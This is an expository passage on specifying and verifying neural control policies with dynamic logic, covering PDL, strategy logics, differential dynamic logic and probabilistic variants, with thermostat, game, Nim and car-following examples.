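# Specifying learned policies in dynamic logic and extracting programs from neural policies

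## Policies, programs and the logic of programs

A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action. The agent may be a robot arm, a game-playing system or the software that runs a heating plant. Engineers now often train a neural network to act as the policy instead of writing the rule themselves. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s for programs written by people, is a branch of modal logic (the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly"). Its formulas can contain programs, and such a formula is true when the program must, or may, lead to a certain result. Applying dynamic logic to a neural network is awkward because its formulas describe programs, and a trained network does not contain a program in a form that a person can read.

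### Policies and the loop they run in

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function that scores an action taken in a state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A deterministic policy π maps each state to an action, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in state s.

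A running policy forms a loop with its environment. The policy gives an action for the current state, the action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs this loop many times and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. After training, the reward is no longer used, and the agent's behavior depends on the policy and on how the environment responds. A formal description of that response is called an environment model, or the plant in control engineering.

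Many agents never see the full state. For example, a camera image of a corridor does not show whether the robot has already delivered its parcel. In such a *partially observable* process, the agent receives only an observation, so a good policy may need memory. A policy with memory uses one function to compute the new memory from the old memory and the latest observation, and another to compute the action from the new memory. If the memory can take only finitely many values, the policy is a finite-state controller. In a recurrent neural network, the memory is a list of real numbers. A policy with memory differs little mathematically from a memoryless one, since we can always treat the memory as part of the state.

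In a neural policy the function is a trained network. A small one takes a list of numbers x as its observation, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds some constants, replaces every negative result with zero, multiplies by a second table, and outputs the action with the highest score. Every policy of this shape runs the same few lines of code, so a good driving policy differs from a bad one only in these numbers. Nobody has written a rule such as "if the car ahead brakes, brake", a list of intended moves, or a diagram of modes such as "approaching" and "overtaking". The network could still behave exactly like a small automaton, or compute something that could fairly be called a plan, but somebody would have to find that structure and show that it is there.

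### A logic with programs inside its formulas

Dynamic logic in its present form goes back to Pratt's *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic* (1976), which grew out of notes for a course on programming semantics. Some of the students suggested the link with modal logic to him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*. Pratt treated a program as a set of pairs of states. The pair (s, t) belongs to program α if α can finish in t when started in s. A program with free choices may have many pairs that start from the same s, while a program that never finishes when started in s has no pairs that start from s.

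Two operators connect programs with statements. The box formula [α]φ is true in s if φ is true in every state t that α can reach from s. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ is true in s if φ is true in at least one such t. Either operator can be defined using the other, since ⟨α⟩φ is equivalent to ¬[α]¬φ. If α cannot finish from s, then [α]φ is true in s for every φ, which will matter for controllers.

Pratt's logic had variables, assignments and quantifiers. Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, removed all of that and kept the skeleton, which goes by the name PDL. Its atomic formulas are letters, each true or false in a given state. Its atomic programs are bare labels, each with its set of pairs. Everything else comes from combining these. Formulas combine through "not", "or" and the box; programs combine in four ways:

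| Program | Reading | When (s, t) belongs to it | Law for the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ; β | do α, then β | α leads from s to some u, and β from u to t | [α ; β]φ ↔ [α][β]φ |
| α ∪ β | do either α or β | α or β leads from s to t | [α ∪ β]φ ↔ [α]φ ∧ [β]φ |
| ψ? | go on if ψ is true, else fail | s = t, and ψ is true in s | [ψ?]φ ↔ (ψ → φ) |
| α∗ | repeat α any finite number of times, possibly zero | a finite chain of α-steps leads from s to t | [α∗]φ ↔ φ ∧ [α][α∗]φ |

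The test ψ? looks odd as a program, because it changes nothing. Its use is to block. Where ψ is false the test has no pairs, so any sequence that begins with it has none either. That is enough to recover ordinary programming constructs:

- *if ψ then α else β* is (ψ? ; α) ∪ (¬ψ? ; β). Formally this is a free choice, but in any given state one of the two branches fails at its test.
- *while ψ do α* is (ψ? ; α)∗ ; ¬ψ?. The repetition may stop at any point, but the last test throws away every run that stopped too early.

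The laws in the right-hand column are axioms of PDL. The axiom for sequence splits a compound program into its steps, and the axiom for choice requires the result to hold on both branches. Proofs also need ordinary propositional reasoning, the distribution axiom [α](φ → ψ) → ([α]φ → [α]ψ), and the rule that if φ is a theorem then so is [α]φ.

Repetition needs something more, because the law for α∗ only peels off one pass and leaves another α∗ behind. The missing piece is induction:

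> From φ → [α]φ, infer φ → [α∗]φ.

If one pass through α always preserves φ, then any number of passes does. Such a φ is a loop invariant. Krister Segerberg proposed an equivalent set of axioms in 1977, with induction as an axiom instead of a rule. In early 1978 he found a flaw in his proof that they were complete, which he later repaired. Rohit Parikh published a completeness proof in 1978, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as the first. Completeness means that every PDL formula that is true in all models can be derived from these principles.

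### A thermostat

Take a room with three temperatures, cold, mild and too hot, and a controller with two actions, *heat* and *wait*. The environment model is a small table:

| Temperature now | after *heat* | after *wait* |
|---|---|---|
| cold | mild | cold |
| mild | too hot | mild or cold |
| too hot | too hot | too hot or mild |

The policy is a program of two lines, which will go by the name *step*:

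    if cold then heat
    else wait

The controller runs *step* repeatedly. The claim to prove is that a room that is not too hot at the start never becomes too hot. As a formula, this is J → [step∗]J, where J means "not too hot", that is, "cold or mild".

1. Spelled out with tests, *step* is (cold? ; heat) ∪ (¬cold? ; wait).
2. By the law for choice, [step]J is equivalent to [cold? ; heat]J ∧ [¬cold? ; wait]J.
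3. By the laws for sequence and test, that is equivalent to (cold → [heat]J) ∧ (¬cold → [wait]J).
4. The left half is true in every state, because from cold the action *heat* leads only to mild.
5. For the right half, assume J. A room that is neither too hot nor cold is mild, and from mild the action *wait* leads to mild or cold. So J → [step]J is true in every state.
6. By the induction rule, J → [step∗]J.

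Line 5 requires the step to hold in every state because checking it only where the controller starts can miss a failure. Consider an *eager* controller that heats unless the room is already too hot. From a cold room, one pass of *eager* gives a mild room, so J → [eager]J is true in the cold state. But it is false in the mild state, where *heat* makes the room too hot, so *eager* can overheat a cold room in two passes.

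The thermostat is also simpler than most examples because the property of interest is itself an invariant. Suppose we add a fourth temperature, warm, which is still acceptable, but heat stored in the radiators can make a warm room too hot even while the controller waits. The two-line policy never brings a cold or mild room to warm, so the room is as safe as before. But "not too hot" is no longer an invariant, because one pass from warm can break it. The proof now needs the stronger condition "cold or mild", which every pass preserves and which implies safety.

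Finding such a condition is the hard part of a loop proof. Pratt showed that if a claim "P before, R after" is true of a loop, then some invariant follows from P and implies R, provided the assertion language is rich enough to describe the states the loop can reach. He also showed that this proviso can fail. He gave an example, in a language with variables and uninterpreted functions, of a loop around a single assignment for which no procedure can list all the true before-and-after claims.

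The example uses *step∗* rather than "while true do step" because a thermostat should run forever, and a program that runs forever has no final states. Its set of pairs is therefore empty, and every box formula about it is true, including the one whose postcondition is that the room is both cold and too hot. Pratt met this problem with operating systems and recommended α∗, which covers the state after every finite number of passes. This is the information one wants about a controller. The theorem still depends on the table. If sunlight can warm the room while the heater is off, the theorem is correct for the table but does not apply to that room.

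People have used PDL on controllers of industrial size when the rules were explicit. The lecture slides *Dynamic Logic* (Ulbrich and Schmitt, 2026) describe work that Carsten Sinz and three colleagues published in 2002 on IBM's System Automation, which starts, stops and moves applications in data centres according to rules of the form "when this condition holds, set that variable". Because the rules were already written down, each one translates directly into a test followed by an action, and the whole controller is the repeated choice among them, R = (rule₁ ∪ … ∪ ruleₙ)∗. One of the properties checked was ⟨R⟩[R]p → [R]⟨R⟩p, which means that if some order of firing the rules can make p true for good, then no other order makes p unreachable. About 40 rules produced some 1,500 Boolean variables. A solver needed less than a second, and the check found violations before deployment.

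### Hoare logic and temporal logic

The older way to reason about programs is Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its statements are triples {A} α {B}, which mean that if A is true before α runs and α finishes, B is true at the end. Dynamic logic writes this as A → [α]B. All of Hoare's rules for combining programs follow from the PDL axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows line by line.

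Dynamic logic treats the box as a formula like any other, so one can negate it, nest it and combine it with formulas about other programs. A Hoare triple can express that α never finishes ({true} α {false}), but not that it does finish. In dynamic logic, ⟨α⟩true expresses that α can finish. Fischer and Ladner also show how to express that two programs α and β are equivalent, which holds if ⟨α⟩P ↔ ⟨β⟩P is true in all models for a letter P that occurs in neither program. This test is useful when one program is meant to replace another.

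Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to program verification in 1977, leaves the program out of the formula. Its formulas describe runs of a system, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The thermostat's safety property becomes "always not too hot". The thermostat itself is part of the model against which one checks the formula, so a different policy means a different model. In PDL, one formula can cover both policies in the same room. The formula [step∗]¬hot ∧ ⟨eager∗⟩hot, which is true from a cold start, means that the two-line policy never overheats the room but the eager one can.

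Temporal logic is better suited to cases where what happens during a run matters. PDL records only where a program starts and where it can end, which is why Abramsky (2016), in *Information, Processes and Games*, classes dynamic logic as a static theory, while conceding that not everyone would agree. In the three-temperature room, ⟨heat ; wait⟩mild is true in the mild state, but the formula does not show that the room was too hot after *heat*. PDL also cannot express that an overheated room will eventually cool. In this model the room may never cool, since *wait* may leave it too hot each time. To express that an endless run is possible, one has to add an operator for infinite repetition, as Robert Streett did in 1982.

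Lange (2005) notes in *Model Checking Propositional Dynamic Logic with All Extras* that temporal logics had more success than PDL as specification languages, and that a more expressive related logic, the modal μ-calculus, soon overtook PDL for reasoning about programs. Still, a notation that names the policy is convenient when the environment stays fixed and the policy is in doubt.

### What it costs to decide

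Dynamic logic raises two computational problems that differ greatly in difficulty. The first is validity, which is whether a formula is true in every state of every model. Fischer and Ladner proved that if a formula of size n is true in some state of some model, it is also true in some state of a model with at most 2ⁿ states, so a procedure can in principle decide validity by searching all models up to that size. They also proved that every method needs at least roughly exponential time in the worst case, even for formulas with a single atomic program and no tests, choices or sequences. Pratt later proved a matching upper bound, and the problem is now known to be EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

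The other problem is to check a formula against one given finite model, as with the thermostat and its table. This takes little computation. Fischer and Ladner gave a polynomial-time method, and Lange notes that linear time is enough for plain PDL. His own algorithm represents each atomic program as a square table of zeros and ones, three by three for the thermostat, with a one wherever the program leads from the row's state to the column's. Sequence is then matrix multiplication, choice merges two tables, and repetition puts a one wherever a chain of steps leads from the row's state to the column's.

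Checking a policy against a given environment model is the easier computational problem in theory, but the model can be too large. Ten sensor readings with a hundred levels each already give 10²⁰ states, and a neural policy usually takes real numbers as input, so no finite table can list all its inputs. PDL could still include the network as an atomic program, but the network would then be only a label, and the axioms would not help determine which actions it leads to.

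Applying dynamic logic to a neural policy raises three questions: what the logic can state about the policy, what can be proved, and what can be extracted from the network so that the logic has an ordinary program to work on. To state properties of the policy, the logic would need at least arithmetic, so that a formula can refer to the numbers that go into the network and the action that comes out. For physical systems, it also needs programs that contain differential equations. Line 5 of the thermostat proof could be checked by looking at a table, while the same step for a network is a claim about infinitely many inputs to a function that nobody designed by hand. Researchers have put a good deal of effort into extraction. Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable substitute to a trained policy, half of them using decision trees. A proof about the substitute carries over to the network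 only if the two agree in the respects on which the proof depends.

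## Strategies written as programs

Before extracting a program from a neural policy, we must decide what counts as a program. Logicians have studied a similar question about games. They call a player's policy a *strategy*, and a strategy may permit more than one move in a given position. The opponent corresponds to a robot's environment, which the robot also doesn't control.

Most logics of games can express that a player has some strategy for reaching a goal, but they have no notation for the strategy itself. In *In Praise of Strategies*, van Benthem (2010) objected that this hides the crucial information behind the words "there is". In chess, for example, a theorem that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 implies that either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which, because the game tree is too large (van Benthem, 2008, *Decisions, Actions, and Games, A Logical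 Perspective*). Van Benthem wanted a language for defining, comparing and combining strategies, and he proposed PDL because it already does this for programs.

### A strategy as a relation

His example is a game of two steps. Player j chooses *a* or *b*, and then player i chooses *c* or *d*. The letter p stands for some property of the outcome, such as "i wins":

| j's move | outcome if i plays *c* | outcome if i plays *d* |
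|---|---|---|
| *a* | not p | p |
| *b* | p | not p |

Let move_j be the free choice among all of j's moves, and move_i the free choice among all of i's. The formula [move_j]⟨move_i⟩p is true at the start, so whatever j does, i can reply with a move that makes p true. But the formula doesn't specify which move that is.

To name the answer, van Benthem treats a strategy as a set of pairs of positions, just as PDL treats a program. On the player's own turns the set contains only the moves that the strategy allows, and on the opponent's turns it contains every move. The game above has six moves in total, two for j and four for i. The winning strategy keeps four of them: both of j's, *d* after *a*, and *c* after *b*. With letters that are true only in the position they name, i's part of it is the program

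σ = (after_a? ; d) ∪ (after_b? ; c)

In *Reasoning About Strategies*, van Benthem gives a PDL formula for the claim that σ keeps the game within positions where φ is true, however the opponent plays:

[((turn_i? ; σ) ∪ (turn_j? ; move_j))∗]φ

This is his explicit forcing modality. The program in the box runs the game. It follows σ on i's turns, allows any available move on j's turns, and repeats this under the star. It has the same form as the thermostat loop, with an opponent in place of the room. Since p only matters at the end of the game, we take φ to be end → p and check it from the start.

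1. After zero passes the game is at its first position, which is not an end, so end → p is true.
2. After one pass j has played *a* or *b*. Neither position is an end.
3. After two passes σ has answered *a* with *d*, or *b* with *c*. Both positions are ends, and p is true in both.
4. A third pass is impossible, because at an end it is nobody's turn and both tests fail.

If i used the strategy "always *c*" instead, two passes could lead to the outcome of *a* and then *c*, where p is false.

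The formula would be true even if σ were a program that always fails, because the game would stop after j's move, no run would reach an end, and end → p would be true throughout. Van Benthem's definition therefore requires a strategy to provide at least one move on each of the player's turns.

The same problem affects plans. In an example from Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2019), in *The Dynamic Logic of Policies and Contingent Planning*, a friend gives you a lift and drops you at the train station or the bus station, depending on traffic. The tram to work leaves only from the train station. Consider the plan *ride ; tram*. The formula ⟨ride ; tram⟩work is true because the plan can succeed, and [ride ; tram]work is also true because an attempt that gets stuck at the bus station is not a complete run. The plan can still leave you stranded. Bolander and colleagues add a third operator,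 which also requires every next action to be possible. For this plan it amounts to

⟨ride⟩true ∧ [ride](⟨tram⟩true ∧ [tram]work)

and this is false, since there is no tram at the bus station. The difference matters for extraction. A network always outputs some action, but a program with tests can come to a state where none of its tests is true. An ordinary box formula counts that as success.

A logic that names strategies still needs to say "there is a strategy". Saying that a player cannot reach a goal means denying that any strategy works, and van Benthem concedes that no natural formula about a named strategy can replace this. *Strategy Logic*, by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, lets formulas quantify over strategies directly. The logic is decidable, but in general the running time of its decision procedure exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

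### The lookup-table objection

PDL can define every strategy in a finite game if each position s has a defining formula def_s that is true only at s. A strategy in such a game is a finite set of pairs (s, t), each connected by some move a. Each pair becomes the program def_s? ; a ; def_t?, and the union of these programs defines the strategy. Van Benthem calls this a "trivial result", though he also takes it as a sign that PDL is a promising approach.

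So any finite policy is already a program, in the sense that a lookup table is one. The ten sensors in the previous section have 10²⁰ possible combinations of readings. Suppose the policy is to brake if the third sensor reads above 50 and to drive on otherwise. An ordinary program for this policy has two branches, whereas the table has 10²⁰ entries, and a proof that simply followed the table would have to check them one at a time. The program must therefore also be short to be useful.

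Most policies have no short program. With N positions and two actions, there are 2ᴺ policies, and a table of the action at each position takes N bits. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs of under N − 10 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. Trained policies are not a random sample, and some may well have short programs, but we cannot assume that they do.

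A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each takes up 320,000 bits, which is tiny compared with a table of 10²⁰ entries. Measured in bits, the network is already a short program, so bit count is not quite the right measure either.

Van Benthem has an even shorter example, the strategy "be successful":

turn_i? ; move_i ; ({i}φ)?

Here {i}φ means that i has some strategy that keeps the game within φ. So the program amounts to "make any move after which you can still succeed". It works whenever any strategy works, but it is useless as advice, because carrying out its test requires having already solved the rest of the game. He points out that informative strategies mostly test the present or the past. A good extracted program therefore needs tests that are few and easy to compute.

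Another reason to prefer a rule to a table is that the game may change. In workshop notes from 2012, *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategies*, van Benthem suggests that a good strategy should survive small changes in the game, and observes that many do not. A table has no entry for a new position, whereas a rule such as "copy the opponent's last move" still applies, although somebody would have to check that it still works.

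A network that takes real numbers as input violates both assumptions of the definability result. It has uncountably many positions, but PDL has only countably many formulas, so most positions have no defining formula. Bolander and colleagues encounter a similar problem in a finite setting. If an action has two outcomes in which the same letters are true, a policy can assign a different next action to each, but there may be no formula, and hence no program, that distinguishes them.

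The solution is to define regions instead of single positions. In the small network of the previous section, each hidden unit either passes its result on or replaces it with zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the action depends only on linear inequalities between the inputs. If we allow such inequalities as tests, which goes beyond PDL, the network is equivalent to a finite list of rules, with one group for each pattern. This is the continuous counterpart of the trivial result, and the same objection applies. A single layer of 50 hidden units allows up to 1,276 patterns with two inputs and up to about 13 billion with ten.

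### Structure and size

One response to the objection is to build strategies from parts. Ramanujam and Simon (2008), in *Dynamic Logic on Games with Structured Strategies*, start from rules of the form [ψ ↦ a], which means "play a wherever ψ is true" and allows any move elsewhere. They combine rules with "or" and "and", and add a conditional π ⇒ σ, which means "if the opponent's moves so far fit π, play σ". A complete strategy for k positions is still a list of k rules, but a specification can be much shorter, and their formulas express that some strategy fitting the specification guarantees the goal.

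The programs of Ramanujam and Simon's logic are pairs of a game and a specification. The program (g₁, π) ; (g₂, σ) describes a player who watches the opponent follow π in the first game and responds with σ in the second. Ramanujam and Simon prove that their axioms are complete and that validity is decidable. They consider van Benthem's complete descriptions appropriate for finite game trees but unsatisfactory for games on graphs. On a graph, play can return to the same position and a strategy may respond differently each time, so a list of positions does not determine what the player does.

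Ghosh, Konar and Ramanujam later argue in *Strategy Composition in Dynamic Games with Simultaneous Moves* that partial plans are the realistic case. A player with limited time and memory cannot search the whole game tree and instead relies on local heuristics, such as promoting a pawn in chess. One of their examples is a copying strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players cooperate or defect in each round. The player defects in the first round, then cooperates if the opponent has always cooperated and defects if the opponent has always defected. If the opponent has done both, the plan leaves the move open.

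The conditional π ⇒ σ only makes sense if the player has a record of the opponent's moves. A driving network receives distances and speeds, which may not determine whether the other driver's moves fit π. A shrinking gap, for example, may mean that the car ahead braked, that the road slopes, or that a sensor is wrong. The forcing formula needs less, since move_j only has to include everything the environment might do. But someone still has to specify those possible moves, and for a real road this requires assumptions about physics and other drivers.

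Several agents, such as a fleet of robots, can also act at once. *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (van Eijck, 2013) treats each complete set of choices, one per player, as an atomic program. An individual strategy is the union of all complete sets that contain that player's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, "player 1 cooperates" leads from any state to two possible states, one for each choice by player 2. Group strategies work the same way. If three voters decide by plurality and voters 2 and 3 both vote for candidate c, then c wins in every run of that program, whatever voter 1 does. The language can express notions such as Nash equilibrium, but only for games in which every player has finitely many options. If a controller may choose any real number as a steering angle, the union would have infinitely many members, and PDL has no program for it.

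None of these systems limits how long a strategy may be. Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano built such a limit into the logic using natural strategies. A natural strategy is an ordered list of condition-action rules, and the player follows the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always "true", so some rule always applies. The size of a strategy is the total length of its conditions, and formulas can express that a player can reach a goal with a strategy of size at most k.

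In the two-step game, a strategy of size 1 can only be "true ↦ c" or "true ↦ d", and player j can defeat either. With size 2, player i can use "after_a ↦ d, true ↦ c" and force p. So i can win with k = 2 but not with k = 1, and saying only that "i has a strategy" leaves out this difference.

Of these ideas, the size limit carries over best to continuous inputs. It also works with infinitely many positions, as long as the conditions may contain inequalities. For example, "if the gap is under 20 metres, brake; otherwise, drive on" is a short strategy that covers infinitely many inputs. But the formula is true whenever some short strategy reaches the goal, and the trained network may reach the same goal in a completely different way. The short strategy would then be a candidate to replace the network but would describe it poorly.

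### When a player cannot see every move

In a variant of the two-step game, j moves in secret, and i has to choose between *c* and *d* without knowing whether j played *a* or *b*. Van Benthem uses this variant to separate knowing that one has a winning move from knowing which move it is. K_i means "player i knows that". After j's move, K_i(⟨c⟩p ∨ ⟨d⟩p) is true, because in either position one of the two moves leads to p. But K_i⟨c⟩p and K_i⟨d⟩p are both false, because i does not know which position she is in.

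Player i can no longer use the program σ because she cannot carry out its tests. Game theorists therefore accept only *uniform* strategies here, which prescribe the same move in positions that the player cannot tell apart. The only such strategies are "always *c*", which loses to *a*, and "always *d*", which loses to *b*. Player j cannot force a win either, so neither player has a winning strategy. If i tossed a fair coin, she would have an even chance of winning whatever j did, but PDL cannot express this because it has no probabilities. The same limitation applies to any policy that chooses its actions at random.

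Ronald Fagin and three colleagues described the *knowledge program*, a suitable kind of program, in 1995. Its tests may only be statements about what the player knows, such as "if you know that ψ, play *a*". Such a statement has the same truth value in all positions that look alike to the player, so the program cannot treat them differently. Van Benthem states that in finite games with imperfect information whose positions all have defining formulas, the uniform strategies are exactly those that knowledge programs define.

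A neural policy is automatically uniform in the sense that the same input and memory give the same output. This is a very weak restriction when inputs are continuous, because two situations hardly ever produce exactly the same numbers. It would be more natural to count two inputs as indistinguishable when they differ by less than the sensor's error. But then a gap of 10.0 metres may be indistinguishable from 10.1, and 10.1 from 10.2, while 10.0 and 10.2 can be told apart. Van Benthem's models do not allow this, since they require that if x looks like y and y looks like z, then x looks like z. A strategy that had to choose the same action for both inputs in every indistinguishable pair would also have to choose the same action at every distance.

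### Strategies from proofs

Constructive game logic starts with a proof that a player can win and extracts the strategy from it, whereas the approaches so far start with a strategy and then prove that it works. In *Constructive Game Logic*, Bohrer and Platzer (2020) extend dynamic logic with arithmetic and with two players, so that each choice in a program belongs to one of the players. A classical proof that a player wins may distinguish two cases that nobody can tell apart during play, but a constructive proof may only distinguish cases that an algorithm can decide. Bohrer and Platzer can therefore turn every proof that the player on the constructive side wins into a program that plays the winning moves.

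One of their examples is a version of Nim in which two players take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from a counter, and whoever empties it loses. If the counter starts at a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, the second player can win by answering 1 with 3, 2 with 2, and 3 with 1. Each pair of moves then lowers the counter by 4, which keeps the remainder at 1. For example, if the counter starts at 9 and the first player subtracts 2, the second player also subtracts 2, which leaves 5. If the first player then subtracts 3, the second player subtracts 1, and the first player has to take the last one.

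The condition "remainder 1" is a loop invariant. Proving that every round preserves it requires a reply to each of the opponent's three moves, and these replies are the strategy. The rule takes one line and covers every suitable starting number, while a table would need infinitely many entries. So, at least in this game, neither finiteness nor a defining formula for each position is necessary.

Real numbers are more difficult. In another of their examples, one player cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The chooser can always get at least half by comparing the two pieces. Bohrer and Platzer restrict this logic to rational numbers because an algorithm can always decide whether two rationals are equal and, if not, which is larger. No algorithm can always do this for real numbers given digit by digit. If the size of a piece begins 0.5000, further digits may show that it is more than half,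 but no finite number of zeros shows that it is exactly half.

A neural policy that outputs the action with the highest score has the same problem. The action switches where two scores tie, and near the tie no fixed number of digits is guaranteed to show which score is higher. A constructive strategy would have to accept either action when the scores are close, so its proof would have to show that both are good there. On an actual computer, the inputs have finitely many digits and the comparison always succeeds, but the proof then has to account for rounding.

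Even when the numbers are rational, the logic is also limited to games in which the players have perfect information and nothing happens by chance. If one tries to write a coin-guessing game in this logic, the guesser can see the coin before guessing.

Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, extend the method to real numbers and to games with differential equations. They also prove that inserting a winning strategy into a game gives an ordinary program with the same guarantee, in which only the opponent still has choices. Suppose two players push or pull a cart from opposite ends, and its velocity is the sum L + R of their forces. If the second player always answers L with R = −L, the cart never moves. Inserting this strategy replaces the second player's choice with the assignment R := −L, and a proof tool for programs without opposing players can handle the rest.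 Van Benthem's forcing formula makes the same substitution for finite games, putting σ in place of i's moves.

A neural network could also compute R from L, but training it doesn't produce a proof that the strategy works. In Nim, the three answers and the reason they work came from the same argument, whereas with a network somebody has to prove the invariant afterwards from the weights.

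## What can be stated about a neural policy

Before anyone can prove an invariant about a network, they need a formula that the network appears in. PDL can only give the network a label. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, which André Platzer developed for physical systems, can do more because its programs can assign numbers to variables and follow differential equations. The network then becomes a single assignment,

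a := g(x)

where x is the list of inputs, g is the function that the trained network computes, and a is the action. The step is opaque, since the formula uses only the output of g and none of the weights behind it.

### The network inside a loop

The simplest claims are about one step. For example, `gap < 20 → [a := g(gap, speed)] a < 0` means that the network g brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres. The box and the diamond mean the same here, because g gives exactly one output for each input. But the claim does not rule out a crash, since the network may brake too gently. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch argues that guarantees for autonomous systems have to cover the network together with its environment.

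Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which the gap changes, and a the following car's acceleration. With their variable names shortened, the safety claim is

start → [(a := g(p, v) ; c := 0 ; (p′ = v, v′ = −a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T))∗] p > 0

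In each pass of the loop, the network sets the acceleration, a clock c starts from zero, and the cars move according to the differential equations. The condition "& c ≤ T" limits this motion to at most T seconds, after which the network must set the acceleration again. The claim has the form start → [(a := g(x) ; environment)∗] safe.

The formula covers every moment of the drive, although each run is finite. Suppose T is 0.1 seconds and we want to check the gap 7.34 seconds after the start. The star allows any number of passes, and the equations may stop at any time up to T. So there is a run with 73 full passes and a last pass of 0.04 seconds, and the box requires p > 0 at the end of it. If every pass had to last exactly T seconds, the formula would check the gap only at the end of each pass and could miss a collision in between.

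Teuber and colleagues also write the network as a dL program, which they call its mirror, that computes exactly g. This gives the formula a precise meaning, but Mitsch warns that including a network verbatim usually makes a proof that covers unlimited time infeasible.

### Reaching a goal

Suppose a robot has to reach a door at the end of a 10-metre corridor. Each pass of the loop moves it one metre forward, unless its wheels slip and it stays where it is. The formula

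⟨(a := g(x) ; environment)∗⟩ door

is true because the wheels might never slip. It is a claim that success is possible, and it remains true if the wheels could also slip forever. Replacing the diamond with a box doesn't help. The star includes zero passes, so the box formula would require the robot to be at the door from the beginning.

One way to state that the robot arrives is to add a deadline. Let n count the passes and let d become 1 when the robot reaches the door. Then [(a := g(x) ; environment)∗](n ≥ 20 → d = 1) means that the robot arrives within 20 passes, provided the model always allows another pass. The formula is true if the wheels never slip twice in a row, because the robot then gains at least one metre in every two passes.

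We can use differential game logic, the basis of Mitsch's framework, to state that arrival is guaranteed without a deadline. In this logic, an opponent can make the environment's choices, and a diamond means that the player can reach the goal whatever the opponent does. This claim is false if slipping is unlimited, as it should be. Mitsch notes that proving such a claim requires either a finite strategy or a function that measures progress towards the goal. The remaining distance in the corridor is such a function because it falls by at least one metre every two passes.

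### Programs that get stuck

Suppose an engineer models the car's maximum acceleration A and maximum braking B by putting the test ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) after the network's step. The box then covers only runs in which the network's output stays in range. A network that always outputs A + 1 would therefore count as safe whenever the car starts at a safe distance, because the loop can't complete a single pass. A real car given that command would probably accelerate as hard as it can.

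A better model limits the command with a := min(A, max(−B, a)) instead of testing it, because a test on the network's output excludes from verification exactly the cases where that output is out of bounds. Tests are useful for assumptions about the environment, such as a maximum wind speed.

A separate formula can rule out stuck programs:

start → [(a := g(p, v) ; environment)∗]⟨a := g(p, v) ; environment⟩ c = T

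After any number of passes, another pass is possible and can last the full T seconds. Writing "true" instead of "c = T" would be too weak, because the differential equations may also run for zero seconds.

### Policies that choose at random

The easiest way to include a stochastic policy is to replace the network's step with a free choice among all actions that have positive probability. The box then means that the system is safe whichever action the policy draws. However, the softmax that usually forms the network's last layer gives every action a positive probability. Even an action with probability 10⁻¹² is one of the choices, so the formula is true only if every possible sequence of actions is safe, whatever the network has learned. An engineer can exclude very unlikely actions before the draw, but the proof then applies only to the modified policy.

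The sizes of the probabilities matter less when the claim is about reaching a goal. McIver and Morgan (2002) observe that whether something happens with probability 1 depends, up to a point, only on "abstract probabilities", meaning which outcomes are possible. If the corridor robot slips independently with the same probability in each pass, it reaches the door with probability 1, whether the chance of slipping is 1% or 99%.

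Other claims about a neural policy depend on probabilities. Dexter Kozen's *A probabilistic PDL* (1985) introduced a probabilistic version of PDL and a polynomial-space procedure for deciding formulas about well-structured programs. Its programs can make random choices but not nondeterministic ones, so they cannot represent an environment whose response is unknown. *A Specification Logic for Programs in the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language* (Pardo et al., 2022) therefore proposed a logic called pDL, whose programs can make both random and nondeterministic choices. In pDL, [α]ₚφ means that φ is true after α with probability at least p, however the nondeterministic choices are made.

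For example, suppose a car meets an obstacle, and its policy brakes with probability 0.99 and otherwise drives on and hits the obstacle. Braking always works on a dry road and works with probability 0.95 on a wet one, and the weather is nondeterministic. The car is safe with probability 0.99 on a dry road and 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 on a wet one. Since the formula [encounter]ₚ safe must hold in either weather, it is true for every p up to 0.9405.

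The guaranteed probability also depends on the order of the choices. *Towards a Proof System for Probabilistic Dynamic Logic* (Johnsen, Kamburjan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Monty Hall game as an example. A host hides a prize behind one of three doors, the player picks a door at random, the host opens an empty door the player did not pick, and the player may switch to the remaining one. If hiding the prize is a free choice made before the pick, switching wins with probability 2/3 wherever the prize is. If the program makes that choice after the pick, the guaranteed probability of winning by switching falls to 0, because the host could always hide the prize behind the player's door. A driving model should likewise fix the weather before the policy draws its action, or the worst case will include weather that depends on that action.

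Johnsen and colleagues also restrict pDL to programs that end with probability 1, so a control loop needs a limit on its number of passes or some other guarantee that it ends. The restriction matters little in the obstacle example, because no useful guarantee for unlimited time is possible there. If each encounter on a wet road independently has a 0.9405 chance of going well, the chance that 100 in a row go well is about 0.2%, and it approaches zero as the number of encounters grows.

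When a bound on the probability of one event is not enough, the assertions in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) can specify a whole distribution, for example that x is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3.

### Memory and imperfect sensors

For a policy with memory h, the network's step becomes (a, h) := g(x, h). The safety claim is then

start ∧ h = h₀ → [((a, h) := g(x, h) ; environment)∗] safe

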